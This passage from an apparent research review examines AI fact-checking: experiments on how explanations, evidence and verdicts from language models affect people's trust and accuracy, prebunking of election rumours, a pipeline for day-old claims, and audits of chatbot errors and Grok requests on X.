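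Attitudes can also change without any change in behaviour. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of reducing the influence of a biased AI-written article. According to Scimex, a science news site, material designed to lower people's trust in AI did so, but did not seem to reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A simple disclaimer also had no effect, but debunking the article afterwards did help.

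People may trust a system more after it has misled them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could shift average belief substantially in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it. A later correction reversed the effect on belief. The researchers' prompts allowed the models to lie, so the result concerns deliberate misuse, but it suggests that a high trust rating is poor evidence that a fact-checker deserves trust.

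### When the evidence is one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues ran the most detailed recent experiment on fact-checking, reported in *Show me the evidence* (January 2026). They recruited 208 people online and asked them to imagine that their job was to publish assessments of claims. Each participant saw eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Each claim came with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B (a mid-sized open model from 2024), the model's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the evidence. Participants had up to five minutes to choose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research".

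Half of the verdicts were wrong, and half came with a certainty above 50%. Three groups of participants each saw a different type of explanation. The first group read why the model had reached its verdict, and the second read which parts of the evidence had made the model more or less certain. The third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty percentage.

| | Explanation of uncertainty (70 people) | Explanation of verdict (69) | No explanation (69) | Everyone |
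|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% | 36% |
| Based the decision on the evidence | 65% | 71% | 68% | 68% |
| Based the decision on the explanation | 59% | 61% | 34% | 52% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% | 64% |

Participants used correct verdicts about twice as often as incorrect ones. They made good decisions, either using a correct verdict or declining an incorrect one, 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. They used verdicts more often when the model's certainty was high (63%) than when it was low (47%).

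These figures don't measure how accurately people judged the claims, because Warren and colleagues did not ask whether the claims were true. They had asked this in an early pilot with three people, who tended to read the evidence and ignore the model. They then changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the AI. The pilot was tiny, but it suggests that readers with good evidence and enough time may have little need for a verdict.

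Participants named evidence more often than any other source as a basis for their decisions, in every group and whether the verdict was right or wrong. In the group that read about uncertainty, however, evidence's lead over the explanation was small enough to be due to chance. Only three of the 208 participants never opened any evidence. Participants without a real explanation opened more evidence, so an explanation probably replaces some reading.

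Participants who reported more trust in the system followed its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). They also used the explanations more (0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The opposite order is also possible. The trust questionnaire came at the end, and somebody who had opened the evidence and caught the model in a mistake would have had good reason to give it a low rating. (The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and following the verdict within each group, which are hard to reconcile with the overall 0.43. They average −0.29, so they may really be the figures for the use of evidence.)

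Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can get at the evidence. This is plausible, but the experiment gives it limited support. Every participant could open the evidence, so there was no comparison group without access. The groups were also fairly small, which makes the results imprecise. People who read an explanation of the verdict used wrong verdicts 4 percentage points more often than people without one, but by a rough calculation the true difference could be anywhere from 4 points less often to 12 points more often.

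The explanations of uncertainty might have done better if the software had written them better. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The first piece of evidence had a headline denying that a professor had said this. In its explanation, the software treated the headline as contradicting the claim, but treated a few words from the same headline as agreeing with it. Some participants found such explanations confusing.

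That headline also came from a fact-check of the windmill story, so participants sometimes had leaked evidence, which they would not have for a new rumour. Participants also could not judge the sources, because Warren and colleagues removed the names so that participants' opinions of particular outlets would not affect the results. The researchers asked them to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable.

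Many participants disliked not being shown the sources, and some tried to guess them from the format and language of the text. Statistics impressed participants. One tended to side with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the screen didn't identify any sources. A language model can easily put precise numbers into a false page. The experiment therefore shows that people will read evidence they are given, but not whether they can recognise false evidence.

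### When a convincing explanation is wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found much more overreliance. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in mid-2023, generated the explanations using ten Wikipedia passages. It gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often readers were right.

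| What readers saw | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, readers with explanations were right 74% of the time and took one minute per claim, while readers with passages were right 73% of the time and took two and a half minutes. But when ChatGPT was wrong, readers with explanations did worse than chance. Their overall accuracy was also slightly lower than the roughly 78% they would have reached by accepting all of ChatGPT's answers.

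Readers who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A careful reader can catch this kind of mismatch between reasoning and label, which also occurred with the Labor Day claim. A consistent explanation built on an invented fact is harder to catch. When asked to argue both for and against the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, ChatGPT wrote that he ranked third in one argument and, correctly, fifth in the other. Readers had to choose between the two, and some believed the wrong one.

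Adding the passages to the explanation raised accuracy on ChatGPT's errors only from 35% to 43%, which seems to conflict with the idea that access to evidence prevents overreliance. One important difference between the experiments is that readers here had to answer true or false even when in doubt, whereas those in Warren and colleagues' study could ask for more research. The passages were also long, at about 1,900 words per claim. But each group had only 16 people, so the difference between 35% and 43% is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion.

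Irons and colleagues tested a similar choice with a newer model. Their 162 participants read answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, and judged whether each was correct. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation by GPT-OSS:20B, a small open model from 2025. The last two columns below are calculated from the other figures.

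| Help available | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 72% | 86% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 65% | 83% | 84% | 81% |
| Explanation | 25 | 87% | 81% | 98% | 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the differences in catching errors are far too large for that. The explanations also raised trust in the AI that produced the answers, from just over 4 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, though they could not have improved that AI. Most of the extra acceptance came on answers that required a list or a summary. For simple facts, such as the location of a study, the kind of help made little difference to accuracy.

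The design probably exaggerates the harm. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer it received, right or wrong. Although the model sometimes produced an objection instead, one prompted to look for mistakes would surely have justified fewer of them.

Whether passages or explanations help readers more depends on how often the model is wrong. In Si and colleagues' experiment, readers with explanations were 8 percentage points more accurate than readers with passages when the model was right and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. If readers behaved the same way at other error rates, the two groups would be equally accurate when the model was wrong on about 30% of claims. At a 10% error rate, readers with explanations would be right 82% of the time and those with passages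 about 77%. At a 50% error rate, readers with explanations would be right 61% of the time and those with passages about 67%. The same calculation with Irons and colleagues' results gives a break-even error rate of about 26%.

Current models probably make fewer errors than this on well-covered claims, and more on new rumours and invented local events. Passages are the safer aid for those rumours and invented events, which most need checking. Readers usually can't tell which kind of claim they have, which is a reason to show them passages for both.

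### Links that few people open

Commercial chatbots usually offer links instead of passages. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of links with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a made-up assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers using ChatGPT and Perplexity, and varied whether each answer was correct, whether it included an explanation and whether it included links.

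Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, but this evidence is limited because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had one.

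Yet Warren and colleagues report that participants opened one or more links only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest that the links may have helped partly because the sources looked credible. If so, readers were judging the source's name more than the page's content. That shortcut is useful when the page supports the answer, but a reputable link would also reassure people when it doesn't. In an earlier experiment they cite, people opened links only about 7% of the time, even for health questions.

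In Warren and colleagues' own study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The evidence was in the same window, the explanations referred to it, and participants knew their task was to evaluate the system. It isn't clear how much each of these contributed, but putting the relevant passage beside the verdict is easy and removes the most obvious obstacle to reading it.

### Wrong and unsure verdicts on headlines

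Headlines are a harder test because people usually see them with little context and may have political reasons to believe them. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some could choose whether to see them, some saw fact-checks written by people, and some saw none. About half the participants reported which headlines they believed, and the rest reported which they would share.

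The measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Discernment was 4.5 points lower with compulsory ChatGPT fact-checks, a difference that could be due to chance, and almost unchanged with optional ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points.

ChatGPT had correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It labelled 4 of the true headlines as false and the other 13 as uncertain. Human fact-checks worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT could hardly do when it labelled so few of them as true. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using that model as a fact-checker, but weaker evidence that people respond badly to AI fact-checks in general.

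Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false. When its verdict on a false headline was "unsure," belief in the headline rose by 9 points and willingness to share it by 10. Readers may have taken "unsure" to mean that the story could well be true. However, this result comes from only two headlines, and something particular to those stories could have produced it.

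People who chose to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that it had correctly labelled false. The fact-checks may not have caused this, because the people who chose to see them may have differed from the others in many ways. For example, someone who already finds a headline believable may be more inclined to check it.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, used a much better system. Across two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot and then rated it again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model from OpenAI, with live web search. One searched left-leaning outlets and was told to reflect left-leaning views, and the other searched right-leaning outlets and was told to reflect right-leaning views. The table gives the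 average change in trust in each study.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict reduced trust in a true headline about as much as a correct one increased it. Readers were somewhat less swayed when a chatbot labelled a false headline true. The chatbots still helped on balance because they labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot, the study and whether the headlines were true. That accuracy is probably the main reason the result looks so much better than the one for ChatGPT 3.5.

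"Unverifiable" lowered trust in three of the four cases, while "unsure" raised belief in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different models, wordings and measures, so they may not conflict. They suggest that readers don't reliably treat an abstention as neutral, though neither compared ways of wording one.

A chatbot's politics made surprisingly little difference. The first study found a clear effect only for true headlines that went against the participant's politics. Correct verdicts on these headlines raised trust less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant than if it seemed moderate. Still, when participants in the second study could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

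These results may somewhat overstate how much the chatbots help. The researchers told the chatbots to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and all the false headlines came from such sites, so the chatbots could often find the answer ready-made. Also, no group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, which would have shown how much ratings change when people are simply asked again.

### Warning voters before they see a rumour

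A language model can also write the correction in advance. Psychologists call this prebunking. People first read a weakened version of a false claim with the arguments against it, in the hope that they will resist the full version later. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 4,293 registered American voters in August 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote articles against five rumours about election fraud, using facts from a government agency. Participants read either one of these articles or an unrelated one about remote work. They all then read an article adapted from Breitbart that promoted the rumour.

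Among people who had read the unrelated article, average confidence in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a scale from 0 to 10. Among those who had read Claude's article, it fell slightly, from 4.85 to 4.78. The prebunking mostly prevented new belief and did little to reduce existing belief. The effect was similar for Republicans, independents and Democrats, and part of it remained a week later. Articles from the finished prompt worked as well as those that people had helped to refine, but the experiment included no articles written entirely by people.

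Prebunking had a smaller effect on confidence in the national election, and that effect disappeared within a week. The preprint describes it as an increase, but confidence fell in both groups, by 0.17 points with prebunking and 0.37 without. The published abstract, reproduced in WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation in Royal Society Open Science*, describes the result better, saying that prebunking "modestly offset declines" in confidence.

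A follow-up by Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, compared articles with chatbot conversations among 5,432 voters in the last days before the 2024 election. Both reduced belief in the rumours, and the reduction lasted into the week after the vote. The articles reduced belief about as much as the chatbots and cost less. Only a tenth of participants were in the article groups, so the study could have missed a small advantage for either format.

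These results are encouraging for recurring rumours, which election fraud stories tend to be, but they are weaker evidence about newly invented ones. In the first experiment, Claude had access to the misleading article when it wrote the reply, and an official source had already published the relevant facts. If someone invents a story about one polling station on the morning of the vote, there is no time to give a model the article or for an official source to publish the facts.

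### What fact-checkers ask for

Professional fact-checkers need more from an explanation than casual readers do, because they have to defend the verdict publicly. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed fact-checkers about what automated systems should provide. Many were sceptical of these systems, though some hoped AI would reduce their workload. The fact-checkers expected an explanation to follow the steps a person would take, and they wanted to be able to verify it, repeat the process themselves, and see where the system was uncertain or lacked information.

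For the claim about the bridge, such an explanation might list the search terms, the pages the system opened and the date on each. It would quote the sentence that led to "refuted" and add that the system had found no council notices from the past year. A fact-checker could then see that the verdict depended on an old page, and ring the council. This explanation is longer than the persuasive one and less pleasant to read. *Show Me the Work* recommends keeping this detail even if it makes the explanation longer, although the fact-checkers also wanted explanations to be specific and easy to verify.

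In interviews, fact-checkers asked for explanations of uncertainty, but these explanations did not clearly help the 208 members of the public in the experiment. Fact-checkers may make better use of them, since they know how to follow up a gap in the evidence, but that would need testing. Their request for a repeatable process is better justified, because a fact-checker who repeats the search does not have to rely on the model's account of what it did. An unfaithful explanation then does less damage.

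### Trust after the first half hour

Most of these experiments lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and the participants were members of the public doing paid tasks. Random assignment makes the experiments good at comparing how two screens affect a single decision, but they are much worse at showing how trust develops. The election studies contacted people again after one to three weeks, but they measured belief in rumours and confidence in elections, not trust in a checker.

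The error rates are also unrealistic. Half of the verdicts in Warren and colleagues' study were wrong, so participants had four chances to notice a mistake in half an hour. Someone who checks three claims a week with a system that is wrong 5% of the time will see a wrong verdict about once every seven weeks, and often won't find out that it was wrong. They could easily stop opening the evidence after months of good answers, or abandon a checker that is usually right after one embarrassing public error. Short experiments don't show which outcome is more likely.

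Participants also know they are supposed to evaluate something, which probably makes them more careful than a person checking a rumour on a phone during an argument. To measure lasting trust, researchers would have to follow the same users for months, record whether they open the evidence, and compare what they accept with verdicts people have checked independently. They would also have to tell only some users about the system's mistakes, since people can hardly adjust their trust to errors they never hear about.

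## Trials on claims less than a day old

New claims are the hardest test for an automated checker. Suppose an explosion shakes a harbour at 9 am, and at 9.20 somebody posts that it killed a dock worker. Any language model available that morning was trained before the explosion, so it contains no information about it. A search at 9.30 may find only two short news items about a loud bang and a police cordon. By the afternoon, thirty articles may disagree about casualties. Nobody has fact-checked the post yet, so there is no earlier verdict to reuse.

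Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a model checks claims less than a day old, because it may have learned the answers to older claims in training. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models predicted PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. Leading models did poorly even with web search, though choosing among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", is harder than judging a claim true or false. The claims covered 18 years, so most were old, and results on breaking news could be worse.

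A false claim can spread widely while fact-checkers wait for better evidence. *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims* (2021) cites research in which half the spread of some very viral false claims happened within ten minutes of publication. It puts the time needed to check one nontrivial claim by hand at one day to two weeks.

*Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (2023) imitates new claims by letting the system search only documents from before each political claim it checks. This limit also hides the first few hours of reporting, which a real checker would have. Developers used benchmarks to score other systems that sound as if they were tested on fresh news, including Putta and colleagues' ClaimCheck, which has "real-time" in its title, and Eldifrawi and colleagues' CAAFC, which looks for newer evidence.

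### How RealTiCheck reaches a verdict

Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested their system, RealTiCheck, on claims from the previous 24 hours. The system searches the web for news about a claim and uses language models for narrow tasks. It then combines its findings into one of two verdicts, that the evidence supports the claim or that it does not.

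On benchmarks, RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. Limiting the evidence to mainstream news raised macro-F1 by 5.9%, limiting it to relevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%. Relevance therefore mattered more than the type of outlet, which fits the earlier results on the harm off-topic passages can do. These gains come from benchmark claims, and on a new story a mainstream filter could exclude the local newspaper that reports it first.

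Arya and colleagues also compared ways of combining several pieces of evidence. Setting a threshold, the share of the evidence that has to support the claim, often worked better than a majority vote. The invented example below shows how the threshold changes the verdict when a search finds ten articles about the explosion.

| Claim | Articles that support it | 25% threshold | Majority vote | 75% threshold |
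|---|---|---|---|---|
| There was an explosion at the harbour | 10 of 10 | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| A warehouse caught fire | 4 of 10 | Supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| It was a terrorist attack | 1 of 10 | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |

The warehouse claim shows why a majority vote might do badly. The six articles that don't support it may have been published before the fire started, or left it out for lack of space. Four reports of a fire are good evidence of one if nobody denies it and the reports are independent. But a checker with a low threshold would also approve a rumour that four websites had copied from one post.

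### Six days with seven fact-checkers

For the trial, Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers, who judged 174 claims over six days. The researchers then compared RealTiCheck's verdicts with those of the fact-checkers.

With a 75% threshold, RealTiCheck's precision on supported claims was 0.88, so about one in eight of the claims it labelled "supported" did not have that verdict from the professional fact-checkers. With a 25% threshold, its F1 on supported claims was 0.83. When the researchers counted only the claims on which the fact-checkers all agreed, the F1 was 0.87.

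How good an F1 of 0.83 is depends on the share of claims that should be judged "supported". If that share were half, a program that always gave that verdict would score 0.67, and RealTiCheck would be clearly better. If it were 71%, the same program would also score 0.83. A high F1 on one verdict can hide poor performance on the other, and in fact-checking, the claims that should not be judged "supported" matter more.

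The separate score for unanimous claims implies that the professionals sometimes disagreed, which limits how well any system can do. If two fact-checkers disagree on 15% of claims, no system can agree with both of them on more than 85%. The rise from 0.83 to 0.87 suggests that some of RealTiCheck's apparent mistakes were on claims the professionals also disagreed about. But people probably agree more on easy claims, so the system should do somewhat better on unanimous claims anyway.

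Having several professionals judge the same new claim is one of the trial's strengths, because this rarely happens in ordinary fact-checking. Arya and colleagues cite a study in which only 6.5% of claims matched between Snopes and PolitiFact from 2016 to 2022.

The trial lasted only six days, though, and averaged 29 claims a day, so a single big story could account for many of them. Claims made during an election or the first week of a war would be very different from those made in a quiet week, and the system might need a different threshold for each. The sample is also small enough to leave the results fairly uncertain. If RealTiCheck labelled 80 claims "supported", for instance, the margin of error on its precision would be about seven percentage points either way, and more if many claims concerned the same event.

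A 20-hour-old claim may have hundreds of articles about it, while a 20-minute-old one may have none, so results for each hour of age would be more useful than one average for all claims less than 24 hours old. People who spread falsehoods also had little time to adapt to the system. If a large platform used it for a year, some of them would learn which sites it searched and try to get their stories onto those sites.

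### When nobody has reported the news yet

RealTiCheck's second verdict covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that nobody has reported yet. The right answer for the post about the dock worker changes through the day. In this invented timeline, the checker uses a 50% threshold.

| Time of search | What the search finds | Two-verdict checker | A fuller answer |
|---|---|---|---|
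| 9.30 am | 2 articles about a loud bang | Not supported | Too early to tell |
| 11 am | 12 articles, one quoting a witness who saw a body | Not supported | One unconfirmed report of a death |
| 3 pm | 30 articles, 20 of which report that a dock worker died | Supported | Supported by the harbour authority's first statement |
| Next day | 60 articles, 25 of which identify the dead man as a visiting lorry driver | Not supported | A man died, but he was not a dock worker |

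The checker returns "not supported" at 9.30 am and again the next day. At 9.30, the absence of reports is almost no evidence against the claim, because the probability that a true claim would already have produced a report (r in the earlier calculation on silence) is close to zero. By the next day, the absence of reports is good evidence against it. A reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell how strong the evidence is.

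Articles that nobody updates are another problem. The ten afternoon articles that don't mention a dock worker may be left over from the morning, and at a 75% threshold they would block the verdict. The 20 articles that repeat the harbour authority's mistake will stay online after the correction. A checker for breaking news therefore has to give more weight to newer reports, even though the newest may be rumours.

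The trial's scoring can't fully reveal these problems. Arya and colleagues compared RealTiCheck's verdicts with what fact-checkers could conclude from the evidence available at the time. That is a fair standard, since the system can't use evidence that hasn't been published yet. But if a claim is true and nobody has reported it, the system and the fact-checkers can both answer "not supported", and the system gets full credit. The scores measure agreement with fact-checkers on the day, which may differ from how often the verdicts turn out to be right.

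### When most flags are wrong

A checker with low error rates can still be wrong most of the time when it flags a post as false. Suppose it screens 10,000 new posts, of which 2% are false, and it catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It would flag 180 false posts and 490 true ones.

| | False posts | True posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
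| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) are right, because true posts are so common that the 5% the checker wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of false posts it catches. The checker's overall accuracy is about 95%, lower than the 98% a program would reach by never flagging anything.

This would be a poor basis for automatic labels, because a platform that marked every flagged post "false" would mislabel nearly three true posts for each false one it caught. Many of those true posts might be eyewitness accounts, which are valuable in the first hour of an emergency. For half its flags to be right, the checker could wrongly flag no more than about 1.8% of true posts, and for 90% to be right, no more than about 0.2%.

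The same checker would be very useful for deciding which posts people should check first. A newsroom with time for 100 checks would find about two false posts by picking at random and about 27 by picking from the flagged posts. Checking only flagged posts would still miss the 20 false posts that the checker passed, so people should also check a few unflagged ones, especially those that are spreading quickly or could do serious harm.

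For very new posts, 5% may be far too optimistic. If the checker flags whatever it can't find support for, it will flag many true posts that no reporter has covered yet. If it wrongly flagged 30% of true posts, it would raise 3,120 flags, and only 180 of them (about 6%) would be correct. That is still three times better than picking at random, but an editor might reasonably stop using it.

The checker's flags are right much more often on posts that people already doubt. With the original error rates, if half of the 10,000 posts were false, about 95% of its flags would be right. Posts that people ask Grok about are closer to this mix, since Grok rated about half of them true. A checker good enough to answer a user's question may therefore be much too unreliable to screen a whole platform.

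This also limits how far the RealTiCheck results generalize. Arya and colleagues describe the system as a tool for potential misinformation, and a random sample of 174 posts with 2% false would contain only three or four false ones. Precision on "supported" verdicts is also a poor guide to how often flags are correct. In the table above, 99.8% of the unflagged posts are true, but only 27% of the flagged posts are false.

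Arya and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to the situation, for example to minimise false positives in routine work or maximise recall during high-stakes events. Whether to raise or lower it depends on what happens to claims that fall below it. If the platform publicly labels them, a low threshold is better because fewer true posts are labelled. If an editor reads them, a high threshold makes sense because the editor then sees every claim that lacks strong support.

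### Errors during breaking news

Chatbots have made many documented mistakes about unfolding events. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cites an Al Jazeera report that Grok wrongly blamed a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash. Cameron Martel, who studies misinformation at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser that AI can be very helpful with often-repeated myths, but that language models have no existing information about current events. A web search supplies some, but only what reporters have published.

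Full Fact's trial was more systematic. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several chatbots just before publishing their article, and again afterward. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. One video showed a fire close to Glasgow's Central Station, but Grok answered that it showed Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv. ChatGPT attributed the same video to an Israeli news outlet and supplied a date and a street in Tel Aviv, which made its wrong answer look well researched. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, identifying genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

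Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. By a count of Full Fact's list, 27 of the 33 errors before publication involved an image or a video, and the other six involved mainly text. In one of those six, Grok said that a council's lease document showed preparations for a government office before Andy Burnham's election to Parliament, but the document had nothing to do with it.

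OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a channel for software developers instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. The second objection is important because a model that cannot open a link can only guess what the picture shows from whatever text it can find. But the model could have said that it couldn't see the picture, and a member of the public might paste in a link too.

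Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. Google ran the retest after Full Fact had published its articles, so it shows that Gemini can handle these claims once somebody has checked them, which is much easier than handling them on the first day.

Huo (2026) reports a more encouraging result in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard to write questions based on falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The falsehoods were already circulating, so journalists had probably had time to examine many of them. The results are compatible with Full Fact's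 if chatbots are fairly good at finding an existing correction but much worse at judging a claim that has none.

Even when reporters have covered an event, a chatbot may search the wrong sources. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit that tested six commercial chatbots on current news from six of the BBC's regional services. Only one of those services publishes in English, yet nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and the chatbots performed worse in Hindi. If the harbour explosion happened in Mumbai, the first good reports might be in Hindi or Marathi, and a checker that relied on English sources could wrongly conclude that nobody had reported it.

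### Asking again after the fact-check

In Full Fact's second round of questions, all the models that had made errors about the Ryanair picture corrected them after the fact-check appeared. Grok also corrected its answer about a fake picture of burning ambulances, and a Gemini model corrected its claim that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Both referred to Full Fact's articles.

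The corrections weren't reliable. Full Fact lists 33 errors from before publication, and five of them recurred afterwards in at least some models. Two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, and Grok still accepted an AI-generated video of a protest about the cost of living. Grok also stopped attributing an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

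Some changes between the two rounds may not be due to new evidence. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive questions about public life. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and a handful of answers were clearly inconsistent over time. A chatbot that is wrong before a fact-check and right afterwards may therefore have changed its answer by chance. The evidence that the fact-check caused the change is stronger when the chatbot cites it, and researchers could identify other strong cases by asking each question several times on the same day.

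## Automated checking on X: Grok and AI-written Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, has two kinds of automated checker. The first is Grok, which answers when anyone replies to a post with "@grok is this true?" The second is AI programs that propose Community Notes, short corrections attached to posts. Volunteers wrote all of the notes until September 2025, when X began letting AI programs propose them too. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful, so people still decide which notes the public sees. Meta has replaced its paid professional fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, according to *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026). It is testing the same change in 16 Latin American countries, according to *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with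 Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The logs of these systems record what people asked, how long they waited and how many others saw the answer, but not whether the answer was right. Speed, coverage (the share of doubtful posts that get a check), accuracy and perceived helpfulness are different measures, and it is easy to mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

### What people ask Grok

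In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another assistant that answers on X, between February and September 2025. A later version of the study, cited by Wack and Warren, lowers the count to 1,555,275, or more than 6,000 a day. People who asked Grok were more often Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats.

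Fact-checking made up only 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots in the first version of the study. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that 17.8% of 169,137 requests to Grok from March to May 2025 were for fact-checking. They covered all languages and had a language model judge the purpose of each request, which may explain why their figure is higher. The other requests were for things like general information, opinions and jokes.

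Wack and Warren collected 47,899 queries from January and February 2026. This was a 10% random sample of replies to Grok that contained phrases such as "is this true", so there were probably about 480,000 of them in those two months. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 78% of the posts it answered about. On 20% its answer was mixed or non-committal, and on only 2% did it decline or avoid the question. Whether 78% is too high depends on how many of the posts anyone could have settled at the time, which nobody has measured. (Grok struggled during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), and unsettled claims are especially common at such times.)

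Of the answers, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no basis. These shares are approximate because Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted the answers. They suggest that most people who ask Grok cannot trace its answer to a particular document. The 30.4% is an upper limit on the share of grounded answers, because a named source may not support what Grok wrote.

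### What 57.9% agreement means

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate posts that people had asked about. In the later version of the study, which covered 188 posts, Grok-3 (a model from early 2025) agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time, so Grok's disagreements with them were not necessarily errors, and a fourth professional might have scored no better.

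A simple model shows how far agreement can fall below accuracy. Suppose every post has one correct label out of three (true, false or mixed), and each fact-checker picks it with probability *p*. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and fall equally on the two wrong labels. Two fact-checkers then agree if both are right or both make the same mistake:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² ÷ 2

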